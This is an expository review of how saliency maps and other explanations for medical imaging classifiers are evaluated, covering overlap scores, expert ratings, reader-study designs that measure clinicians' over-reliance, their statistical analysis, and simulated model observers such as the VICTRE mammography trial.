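The choice of cases can also reverse a ranking. Wienholt and colleagues built MedicalPatchNet, a classifier that divides an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. The squares' scores serve as its saliency map. When the researchers counted only cases where a finding was present and both the map and the radiologists marked an area for it, the better version of this map averaged an IoU of 0.168, against 0.238 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on the ordinary classifier. When they also counted false alarms and missed findings,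 which have an IoU of zero, MedicalPatchNet scored higher, with 0.069 against 0.054.

A map can score well even if it is the same for every patient. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two collections of chest X-rays. Radiologists' outlines marked pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and boxes marked pneumonia. For comparison, the researchers averaged all the marked regions in the training and validation images and used the result as the map for every patient.

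They avoided choosing a single threshold by calculating precision and recall at every threshold. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the marked region, and recall is the share of the marked region that the map highlights. In the 16-square example, precision is 4/7 and recall is 1 at a threshold of 0.3. The final score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and higher is better.

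| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average region for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that significantly beat the average region. Pneumonia tends to appear in certain parts of the lungs, so a map can score well by highlighting those parts in every patient. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate abnormalities instead of relying on a saliency map.

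The researchers also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two networks' maps of the same X-rays, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, XRAI's maps scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad's scored 0.176, while the outlines from two networks trained to outline the abnormality scored 0.976. A doctor might therefore see a very different map after a routine update to the classifier. Both maps could still be right, because two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence.

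Large abnormalities are easier to hit. In one of the collections that Luo and colleagues used, the best model hit 99.3% of enlarged hearts but only 24.1% of nodules (small round spots). CLIP, which had no special training on X-rays, hit 20.6% and 2.5%. Some of the difference between findings is probably luck, since even a random point will often land on an enlarged heart.

Results for one method can also vary widely between studies. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports an average IoU of 0.72 and a pointing game score of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 computed tomography (CT) images, far above Grad-CAM's results on chest X-rays. An overlap score depends on the classifier and the images as well as the method, so it isn't a fixed property of Grad-CAM.

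### Asking experts to rate or describe a map

A marked region shows where an abnormality is but not what makes it suspicious. Dermatologists, for example, look for asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven colour when they check for melanoma, a skin cancer. Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, used these three criteria to assess maps of 100 melanomas that a classifier had correctly identified.

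Two dermatologists, both among the paper's authors, graded asymmetry and borders in each photograph from 0 to 2. They then graded the maps without knowing which method had produced them. For colour, they judged how well the map's warm colours matched the areas of abnormal colour in the photograph. The table shows how far apart the grades were across all three criteria and how each dermatologist later ranked the methods.

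| Method | Same grade | One grade apart | Two grades apart | Preference (dermatologists 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40% | 54% | 6% | 1st, 2nd |
| Grad-CAM++ | 37% | 51% | 12% | 2nd, 1st |
| LIME | 36% | 54% | 10% | 5th, 4th |
| Eigen-CAM | 32% | 54% | 14% | 4th, 5th |
| Score-CAM | 30% | 54% | 15% | 3rd, 3rd |

The paper counts grades that are one apart as partial agreement and reports a combined agreement of 93.6% for Grad-CAM. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two random grades, with each value equally likely, would match 33% of the time and be at most one apart 78% of the time. A map that always received a 1 would never be two grades away from the photograph, so it would always count as at least partial agreement.

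Some of the agreement also has little to do with the lesion. LIME had the best result for asymmetry, with the same grade in 57.5% of comparisons. But LIME divides an image into irregular patches, so its maps are almost always asymmetric, and so are most melanomas. Eigen-CAM had the best result for colour, but it often covered the whole lesion with a rectangle, which included the areas of abnormal colour. Both dermatologists complained that it didn't separate the relevant areas from the rest.

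Ratings of the same method can differ as much as overlap scores do. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), a radiologist with over ten years of experience scored explanations of 60 chest X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), by contrast, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5.

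The choice of images probably explains part of this difference. The PulmoX-Net clinicians saw only X-rays that the classifier had labelled correctly. Twenty of the 60 X-rays in the lung cancer study were healthy, and it isn't clear what a good map of a healthy X-ray should highlight. The lung cancer classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was also only 0.74 in the paper's text and 0.63 in a table. Some of the maps may have accurately shown that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image.

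Rafferty and colleagues also tested their own system, which explains its answer with clinical terms such as "Mass". The radiologist found its explanations fully relevant for all the healthy X-rays and most of the cancerous ones. But a radiologist, quite possibly the same one, had chosen the terms in advance. The radiologist could also easily tell a list of words from a heatmap, so the scoring can't have been blind.

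Open descriptions can reveal problems that a rating would miss. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps for 20 lung CT scans, ten benign and ten malignant. The classifier had misclassified five of the scans. The radiologists marked the areas they considered important and described them in their usual terms, producing 1,009 annotations of 41 distinct areas.

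All the radiologists who described an area agreed on its basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five of the 41 cases. Unanimity is a strict standard, and average agreement was between 50% and 72%, depending on the type of case and whether the classifier was right. Still, the disagreement suggests that highlighting an area isn't enough to tell a radiologist what the classifier has found there. The radiologists saw only one slice of each scan, which makes a nodule harder to tell from a vessel. Since they all had a map, the study can't show whether the maps made their descriptions more or less consistent.

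### When the map misses the lesion

Overlap scores and most of these ratings measure plausibility, so a faithful map scores badly when the classifier relies on something other than the lesion.

Wienholt and colleagues describe a classifier that wrongly reported a pneumothorax. Maps from all four methods they compared highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the treatment. Arun and colleagues point out that much of a chest tube may lie outside the region that radiologists mark, so a map that correctly exposed this shortcut would score lower.

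A mismatch can occur even without a shortcut. Radiologists usually outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while a classifier may need only its edges. This could explain part of the gap between the hit rates of 0.376 and 0.972.

MedicalPatchNet provides a more direct test because its answer is the average of the scores in its map. The map shows how much each square contributed to the answer, though not how the classifier judged what was inside the square. The highest point on the better-performing version's map was inside the radiologists' region in only 48.5% of cases. A low hit rate can therefore have causes other than an unfaithful map.

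High overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In both of Arun and colleagues' collections, XRAI matched the radiologists' marks best but failed the parameter randomization test.

One reply is that a map that looks wrong can be useful even if experts don't know why it looks wrong. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a doctor could ignore the prediction if the map clearly highlights a clinically irrelevant area. The chest tube example shows how this could work. The reply is right in principle, but how useful this is in practice depends on how often maps look wrong when the classifier is right.

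Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 patients, and its maps look wrong for 45 of those 90 and for 8 of the other 10. A doctor who questioned every prediction whose map looked wrong would question 53 and find 8 errors, or 15%, barely better than the 10% expected from picking predictions at random. If the maps looked wrong for only 9 of the 90, the doctor would question 17 predictions, and nearly half would be errors. The low hit rates on chest X-rays suggest that many current maps are closer to the first case.

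A mistaken prediction can also come with a reasonable map. In the study by Gandomkar and colleagues, the classifier wrongly called three benign scans malignant. Most of the radiologists described the areas they marked on these scans as nodules and used words associated with cancer more often than for the other benign scans. They knew the classifier's answer, which may have influenced them, but the maps gave them no obvious reason to reject it.

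Mismatches are probably more useful to developers than to a doctor with a single patient. Clinicians in the PulmoX-Net study saw signs that image artefacts had influenced 9% of the maps, although the predictions for those maps were all correct. Rejecting the predictions would have been a mistake, but a developer would want to know whether the classifier still works without the artefacts.

### Clinical guidelines and current practice

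Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this reply into a formal requirement in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, which proposes five criteria. Two concern the form of the explanation: clinical users should be able to understand it without technical training, and it should be relevant to how they make decisions. The other three concern the method that produces it. The explanation should be truthful, their term for faithful, and the method should be fast enough for clinical use. The last criterion, informative plausibility, is that a user's judgement of whether the explanation looks reasonable should help them tell whether the classifier's decision is good.

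Informative plausibility is a stricter requirement than plausibility alone. A method that always highlighted the lesion would produce plausible maps every time, so experts could not use their plausibility to tell which predictions were wrong. Jin and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on two clinical tasks and concluded that the methods were not suitable for clinical use because they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility.

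Most researchers don't seem to carry out any assessment of this kind. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, classified 387 studies by how they evaluated their explanations:

| Evaluation of the explanations | Studies |
|---|---|
| Assessment by experts or other readers | 10 (2.6%) |
| Numerical test of faithfulness or stability | 4 (1.0%) |
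| Test of clinical usefulness | 3 (0.8%) |
| Explanation shown, but no evaluation identified | 280 (72.4%) |
| No information about evaluation identified | 90 (23.3%) |

The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the reviewers read full papers only when the abstracts and other database records were unclear. Many of the studies also explained predictions from tables of measurements, so the figures aren't specific to saliency maps.

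Studies that do involve users are often small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, 27 of which used images, from a May 2024 search of five databases. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants. Only four of the 82 explicitly compared several explanation methods, so a hospital choosing between Grad-CAM and LIME would find little direct evidence from users. Most studies also didn't record how much their participants knew about machine learning, although this could affect how a doctor interprets a heatmap.

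## Reader studies that measure clinicians' decisions

A saliency map can match an expert's marks and still leave the expert's diagnosis unchanged, or make it worse. Researchers test a map's effect on diagnosis with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of medical images under controlled conditions. The researchers know the correct diagnosis for each image, so they can measure directly whether the map makes clinicians more accurate. The main difficulty is that the map usually comes with the classifier's prediction, which can change a clinician's diagnosis on its own.

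### Why a study needs three arms

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the cases in a study with three groups of doctors, called arms. The first arm reads the images without AI, the second also sees the classifier's prediction, and the third sees the images, the prediction and a saliency map. The table shows the percentage of cases each arm diagnoses correctly, using invented numbers.

| | Classifier right (80% of cases) | Classifier wrong (20% of cases) | All cases |
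|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 63% | 75.0% |
| Prediction only | 90% | 58% | 83.6% |
| Prediction and map | 92% | 45% | 82.6% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by how often the classifier is right. With maps, for example, it is 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 45 = 82.6.

Doctors who see only the classifier's prediction are 8.6 points more accurate than doctors without AI. Doctors who also see the map are 7.6 points more accurate than doctors without AI, so adding the map lowers accuracy by 1 point. Without the prediction-only arm, researchers would probably conclude that explanations improve diagnosis. That arm is the no-explanation baseline for the map, and the arm without AI is used to test whether the classifier is worth using at all.

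The 1-point loss combines a gain of 2 points when the classifier is right with a loss of 13 points when it is wrong. If the classifier is right on a share $p$ of cases, the map's effect in percentage points is

$$2p - 13(1-p) = 15p - 13$$

This is zero when $p$ is about 0.87. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the same map would raise accuracy by 1.25 points. That assumes doctors would treat the better classifier the same way, but they might check its answers less often.

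A researcher also needs the arm without AI to measure over-reliance, because images that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. Doctors without AI are wrong on 37% of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, and doctors with maps are wrong on 55%. The prediction accounts for 5 points of the 18-point difference and the map for 13.

Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers should therefore also report sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that readers identify) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that they correctly judge to be healthy).

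### Including the classifier's mistakes

A study can detect over-reliance only if the advice is sometimes wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, partly to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could make people perform worse. In the invented example, leaving out the classifier's mistakes would turn the map's 1-point loss into a 2-point gain.

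If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 60 cases would contain only about three of its mistakes. Researchers therefore usually include extra mistakes and report clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions. They can then recalculate the overall result for the classifier accuracy they expect in a hospital. Mistakes the classifier really made are best because each one comes with its own map. If researchers invent the wrong advice, they also have to invent the explanation.

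People can lose trust in a classifier that makes too many mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and radiography students looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. The classifier was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the radiographers, even though each person saw just three examinations.

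### Order, washout and a first answer

The simplest design puts different readers in each group, so a reader's experience in one group can't affect their decisions in another. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* did this with 101 physicians in four groups, one of which received no advice. Each group had only 23 to 30 members, so a few unusually good readers could noticeably raise its average.

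If every reader takes part in every arm, differences in skill mostly cancel out, but readers may remember an image when they see it again. A study can reduce this problem with a washout, a gap of several weeks between readings, and by having different readers do the arms in different orders. It can also use new images each time. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 different chest X-rays each, 20 in each of four conditions. They randomised the order of the conditions and enforced three-minute breaks between them. Although the same classifier made all the predictions, they told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that a bad experience with one wouldn't affect trust in the next.

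Researchers can also ask for a diagnosis, reveal the AI's output, and ask again. This shows who changed their mind, but the second answer also benefits from a second look at the image. Doctors often change their answers without any new information. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists classified 200 breast lesions twice without AI, six weeks apart, and their agreement with their own earlier answers was only fair to moderate. A control group that takes a second look without AI would show how much of an improvement comes from looking again.

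Recording doctors' answers before they see the AI's output allows over-reliance to be measured as a rate of switching. In the invented example, suppose the same doctors answer before and after seeing the output, there are only two possible diagnoses, and doctors switch only towards the classifier's answer. When the classifier is wrong, doctors shown the map and prediction go from 63 correct answers out of 100 to 45, so they abandon 18 of their 63 correct answers, or 29%. With the prediction alone, they abandon 5 of 63, or 8%. When the classifier is right, doctors correct 14 of 22 mistakes with the map and prediction, and 12 with the prediction alone. In this example, adding the map makes doctors slightly more likely to accept good advice and far more likely to accept bad advice.

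Doctors who write down an answer before seeing the classifier's result may be less likely to over-rely on the classifier, because people tend to stick with a decision they have already made. A study that asks for this first answer may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a hospital where the result is on the screen from the start.

### What to measure and how to analyse it

Many studies ask doctors how confident they are. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) had 116 clinicians diagnose skin lesions without AI, then with AI predictions, then with both predictions and explanations. Adding the explanations raised confidence and trust. This helps patients only if confidence rises more for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones. Researchers should check whether it does, and also record diagnoses, reading times and how often clinicians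 change their diagnosis.

The analysis has to allow for both readers and cases. If 10 doctors each read 60 images, the study has 600 answers per arm, but they aren't independent. A map may help some doctors more than others, and it may help everyone with one image and nobody with the next. If $R$ readers each read $C$ cases in both arms, the standard error of the map's effect is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC}}$$

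Here $\sigma_R$ is how much the effect varies between readers, $\sigma_C$ is how much it varies between cases, and $\sigma_E$ is the remaining noise in single answers. Suppose these are 5, 15 and 45 percentage points. With 10 readers and 60 cases, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points on each side. An analysis that treated the 600 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval of less than 4 points on each side. A 5-point gain would be significant under that analysis but not under the correct one.

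Recruiting 100 readers for the same 60 cases would reduce the standard error only to 2.1 points, because the cases might be unusual. Ten readers with 600 cases would reduce it to 1.8 points. Researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the map along with the variation between readers and between cases.

### Clinicians who see the shortcut and still follow it

In principle, a faithful map can warn a doctor that a classifier has relied on something irrelevant, such as a side marker. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a survey of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician saw descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary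 disease were as causes. Two cases came without AI predictions and served as the baseline. Six came with AI predictions, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see these with image-based explanations and 231 to see them without.

Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below the baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not restore the lost accuracy, even though they clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

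Students in the husky and wolf experiment noticed the snow when they saw LIME maps, but snow is easy to recognise and they saw several examples together. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone on a chest X-ray can't tell from the highlight that bone density is the problem. Each clinician also had only a handful of cases in which to notice a pattern.

### Explanations that make advice more convincing

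An experiment published in 2024 suggests that highlighting regions of an X-ray can make doctors accept advice more quickly. In the experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis.

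| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in accuracy was significant only when the advice was right. With boxes, physicians also spent less time considering the advice and agreed with it more readily whether it was right or wrong. The type of explanation had no significant effect on their confidence, so a study that measured only confidence would have missed the 7.5-point difference.

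The experiment had no arm without AI and none without explanations, so the 23.6% doesn't show how many of the mistakes the advice caused. The interface also let physicians accept the AI's diagnosis as written, which may have encouraged them to do so. Expert radiologists had prepared the boxes to imitate a good system, and Grad-CAM's hit rates on chest X-rays suggest that real maps would often be less precise.

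Kayser and colleagues compared saliency maps with written explanations. Their participants saw a single suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and said whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The suggestion came alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both. The classifier was right in 70% of cases. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding saliency maps reduced it. The combination was the most useful format. The study had no arm without AI, so it can show what an explanation adds to a prediction but not whether the prediction itself helped.

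The researchers also had three radiologists rate how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Its effect depended on whether the quality of the explanation matched that of the prediction:

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly rated explanation | Helps people notice the mistake | Makes people doubt good advice |
| Highly rated explanation | Persuades people to accept the mistake | Helps people accept good advice |

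In one case, the classifier wrongly suggested atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, and the poor explanations helped participants reject it. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, and the highly rated explanations persuaded participants to agree. A method would therefore be safer if its explanations looked worse when the classifier was wrong than if they were always clinically accurate. In their guidelines, Jin and colleagues call the first property informative plausibility.

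### Lay people and physicians in dermatology

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right on 10 of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction and confidence score either alone or with a Grad-CAM map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early VLM.

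AI assistance raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The next table shows the change in percentage points for each type of assistance.

| Shown with the prediction | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The map made almost no difference, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. When the AI was wrong, however, written explanations did significantly more harm than the prediction alone.

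The figures also suggest that explanations had an effect simply because they made people follow the AI more often. In every row, the loss when the AI was wrong is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain when it was right. If $f$ is the share of people who would change their answer to match the AI, the gain is $f$ times the share who were initially wrong, and the loss is $f$ times the share who were initially right. A more persuasive explanation raises $f$, which increases the gain and the loss by the same factor. An explanation that helped people recognise the AI's mistakes would reduce the loss without reducing the gain.

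GPT-4V wrote its explanations to support the AI's prediction, so it could argue convincingly for a wrong answer. When the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Participants also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. Newer VLMs would probably describe the photographs more accurately, but with the same instructions they might be even more persuasive when the prediction is wrong.

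The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. Each physician judged 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with auto-completion from a list of 445 skin diseases. The AI was right on about 79% of the cases. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone gave the largest gain, 25.8 points, and written explanations gave the smallest, 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the 8.1-point difference between these two formats was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The physicians' confidence rose significantly only with Grad-CAM maps and written explanations, not with the prediction alone.

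Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Expertise may be part of the reason, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by 21 points. Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, even though the doctor has followed bad advice. A task on which physicians do well without AI would be a much better test of whether they resist its mistakes.

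The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that students were more likely than physicians to be "deferential", meaning they got cases right only when the AI did. This measure has a similar problem. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two cases would miss both about 78% of the time without AI, and would then count as deferential without having deferred to the AI. Students who know less dermatology would miss both even more often.

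Half of the design tested the order in which people saw the AI's output. Some participants answered before seeing it, while others saw it first and later reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant, and the share of deferential physicians by 19 points when the AI came with a written explanation. According to the preprint, showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. The journal version's abstract, on a Stanford University page, makes only the weaker claim that this order may lead to stronger anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Asking doctors to answer first is still a sensible precaution, because it takes little effort and lets the hospital record how often the AI changes their minds.

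### Studies that found a benefit

Other reader studies, including the mammography study by Jungmann and colleagues, also report that explanations help. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers diabetic retinopathy, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, in which three radiologists read 912 images, reports the highest final accuracy. A dash in the table marks a condition that the study did not include or for which the result is missing.

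| Study | No AI | Map only | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography (Jungmann and colleagues) | 75.0% | 75.3% | – | 77.8% |
| Diabetic retinopathy (Djoumessi and colleagues) | 61.1% | – | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanoma | – | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | – | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Lung CT | 96.7% | 99.9% | – | – |

The brain scan study most clearly separates the effects of the prediction and the map. The prediction raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy by 5.2 points, and adding a SmoothGrad map raised it by a further 0.8, which was not significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so any benefit from practice or another look would have favoured the map. The small gain is therefore stronger evidence that the map added little.

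The melanoma study found that adding explanations to the prediction produced a significant gain of 2.8 points. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The statistical test compared each dermatologist's average in the two conditions, so it accounted for differences between dermatologists but not for the choice of images. The explanations also give much more information than an ordinary saliency map. In the 2023 study of this kind of system, they named features of melanoma in words and outlined where the AI had found them. This fits the finding that people benefit more from learning what a classifier responded to than from learning only which parts of the image it used.

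Djoumessi and colleagues tested six ophthalmologists on early diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Their classifier, much like MedicalPatchNet, scores small patches of a photograph and averages the scores. The explanation consisted of up to 12 boxes around the patches with the strongest evidence of disease. In each study condition, the ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs, 45 of which the classifier had classified correctly.

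| | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes seem to have helped with mild disease, where the signs are tiny and easy to overlook, but the difference from the prediction alone was not significant (p = 0.13). Their clearest benefit was speed. Practice could explain some of the speedup if the condition with boxes came last, but the ophthalmologists were no faster with predictions than without AI. Boxes around tiny spots could also plausibly save someone from searching the whole retina.

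Three of the study's six readers also co-wrote the paper. The analysis treated the 360 answers in each condition as independent, so the paper's intervals are too narrow. The paper also concludes that the classifier's errors didn't harm the ophthalmologists' decisions, but each condition had only 15 errors, which gave 90 answers from the six readers. Even if those answers were independent, the 95% interval for a difference between two conditions would extend about 15 points on each side, so the study could easily have missed a loss as large as the 13 points in the invented example.

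In the mammography study, the radiologists first saw an occlusion map without the classifier's prediction, and their accuracy barely changed. When they changed a diagnosis because of the map alone, the new answer was wrong 55% of the time. Accuracy reached 77.8% only after they also saw the prediction and its certainty. No condition showed the prediction without the map, so the prediction might have produced the whole 2.8-point gain. The map could still have contributed, since the radiologists reported that they reconsidered when the classifier was 70–80% certain and the map looked plausible.

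Rainey and colleagues also showed the heatmap before the prediction, but got a worse result. On examinations that contained a fracture or other problem, average accuracy for the student and radiographer groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the prediction. Students changed their minds after seeing the heatmap more often than qualified radiographers (23.5% against 14.3%). Many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, so their accuracy is weak evidence of performance in normal clinical work. However, everyone gave an answer at each stage, and the drop after the heatmap was statistically significant.

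The lung CT study has the most impressive results but the weakest design. The radiologists read every image first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. The paper describes no washout period between readings, no second reading without maps and no condition with only the prediction, so familiarity with the images could have improved both speed and accuracy. The maps may also have revealed the classifier's answer, and a version of the classifier made only seven mistakes on a test set of 912 images. A radiologist who blindly followed it would have scored over 99%, so the study could hardly have detected over-reliance.

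The number of images also makes the result look more certain than it is. The test set contained 38 images from each of 24 patients. If the radiologists read this set, as the matching total suggests, an accuracy of 96.7% means each made about 30 mistakes, which could all have come from one difficult patient.

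## Where simulated readers can stand in for clinicians

Medical imaging researchers wanted to run fewer reader studies long before saliency maps of neural networks existed, so they developed model observers. A model observer is a program that searches a set of images for a target, such as a tumour. It lets researchers compare scanners or image-processing software without asking radiologists to read every version. Model observers are the best precedent for simulated reviewers in medicine, although researchers use them to test images rather than explanations.

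### How a model observer scores an image

*Model Observers in Medical Imaging Research*, a 2013 review by He and Park from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes two uses for simulated readers, which it calls model observers. Engineers improving a scanner want an observer that extracts as much information as possible, because software will process the data before anyone sees them. When engineers are choosing between ways to process the image, they want an observer that performs like a radiologist, because a radiologist will look at the result. Trained agents are closer to the first kind of observer, and cognitive models to the second.

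The most common type is the channelized Hotelling observer. It passes the image through a few filters, called channels, each of which responds to detail of a certain size. This turns the image into a short list of responses, $v$. From training images with and without a lesion, the observer calculates $\Delta v$, the average difference in the responses, and $K$, a matrix that records how much the responses vary from image to image. The weights $w$ and the decision score $\lambda$ are then

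$$w = K^{-1}\,\Delta v, \qquad \lambda = w^{T} v$$

A channel gets a large weight if a lesion changes its response a lot and little else does. In this invented example, the observer has two channels whose responses vary independently:

| | Fine detail | Coarse detail |
|---|---|---|
| Average response with a lesion | 5 | 3 |
| Average response without a lesion | 3 | 2 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 |
| Weight | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 |

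An image with responses of 6 and 2 scores 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 5. The average score is 5.5 for images with a lesion and 3.5 for images without one, so an observer with a threshold of 4.5 would report a lesion in this image.

Researchers usually compare scanners by the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen image without one. If the scores in the example follow a bell curve, the AUC is about 0.84.

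Model observers, like trained agents, often outperform people. To match human accuracy, researchers add random "internal noise" to the model observer's decision score. Noise with a variance of 2 would lower the AUC in the example to about 0.76. A researcher could do the same to a trained agent, but random noise wouldn't make it fail on the images people find difficult. He and Park also point out that channels modelled on human vision don't guarantee human-like results, so researchers still need to test people on the same task and images.

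### A simulated trial and a real one

Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, tested whether simulation could have replaced a human trial. Mammography produces a flat X-ray image of the breast, while tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. In the human trial, which took about four years, 31 radiologists read both kinds of image from 326 women.

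The simulated version, called VICTRE, had no human patients or readers. The researchers generated 2,986 virtual breasts, inserted lesions into 1,944 of them, and simulated the path of the X-rays through the tissue. They then used 30 channelized Hotelling observers, each trained on a different sample of images, to look for the lesions, which were either masses or clusters of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits). The table gives the AUC for each technique.

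| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions, simulated | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 |
| All lesions, human | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 |
| Masses, simulated | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 |
| Masses, human | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 |
| Microcalcifications, simulated | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 |
| Microcalcifications, human | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 |

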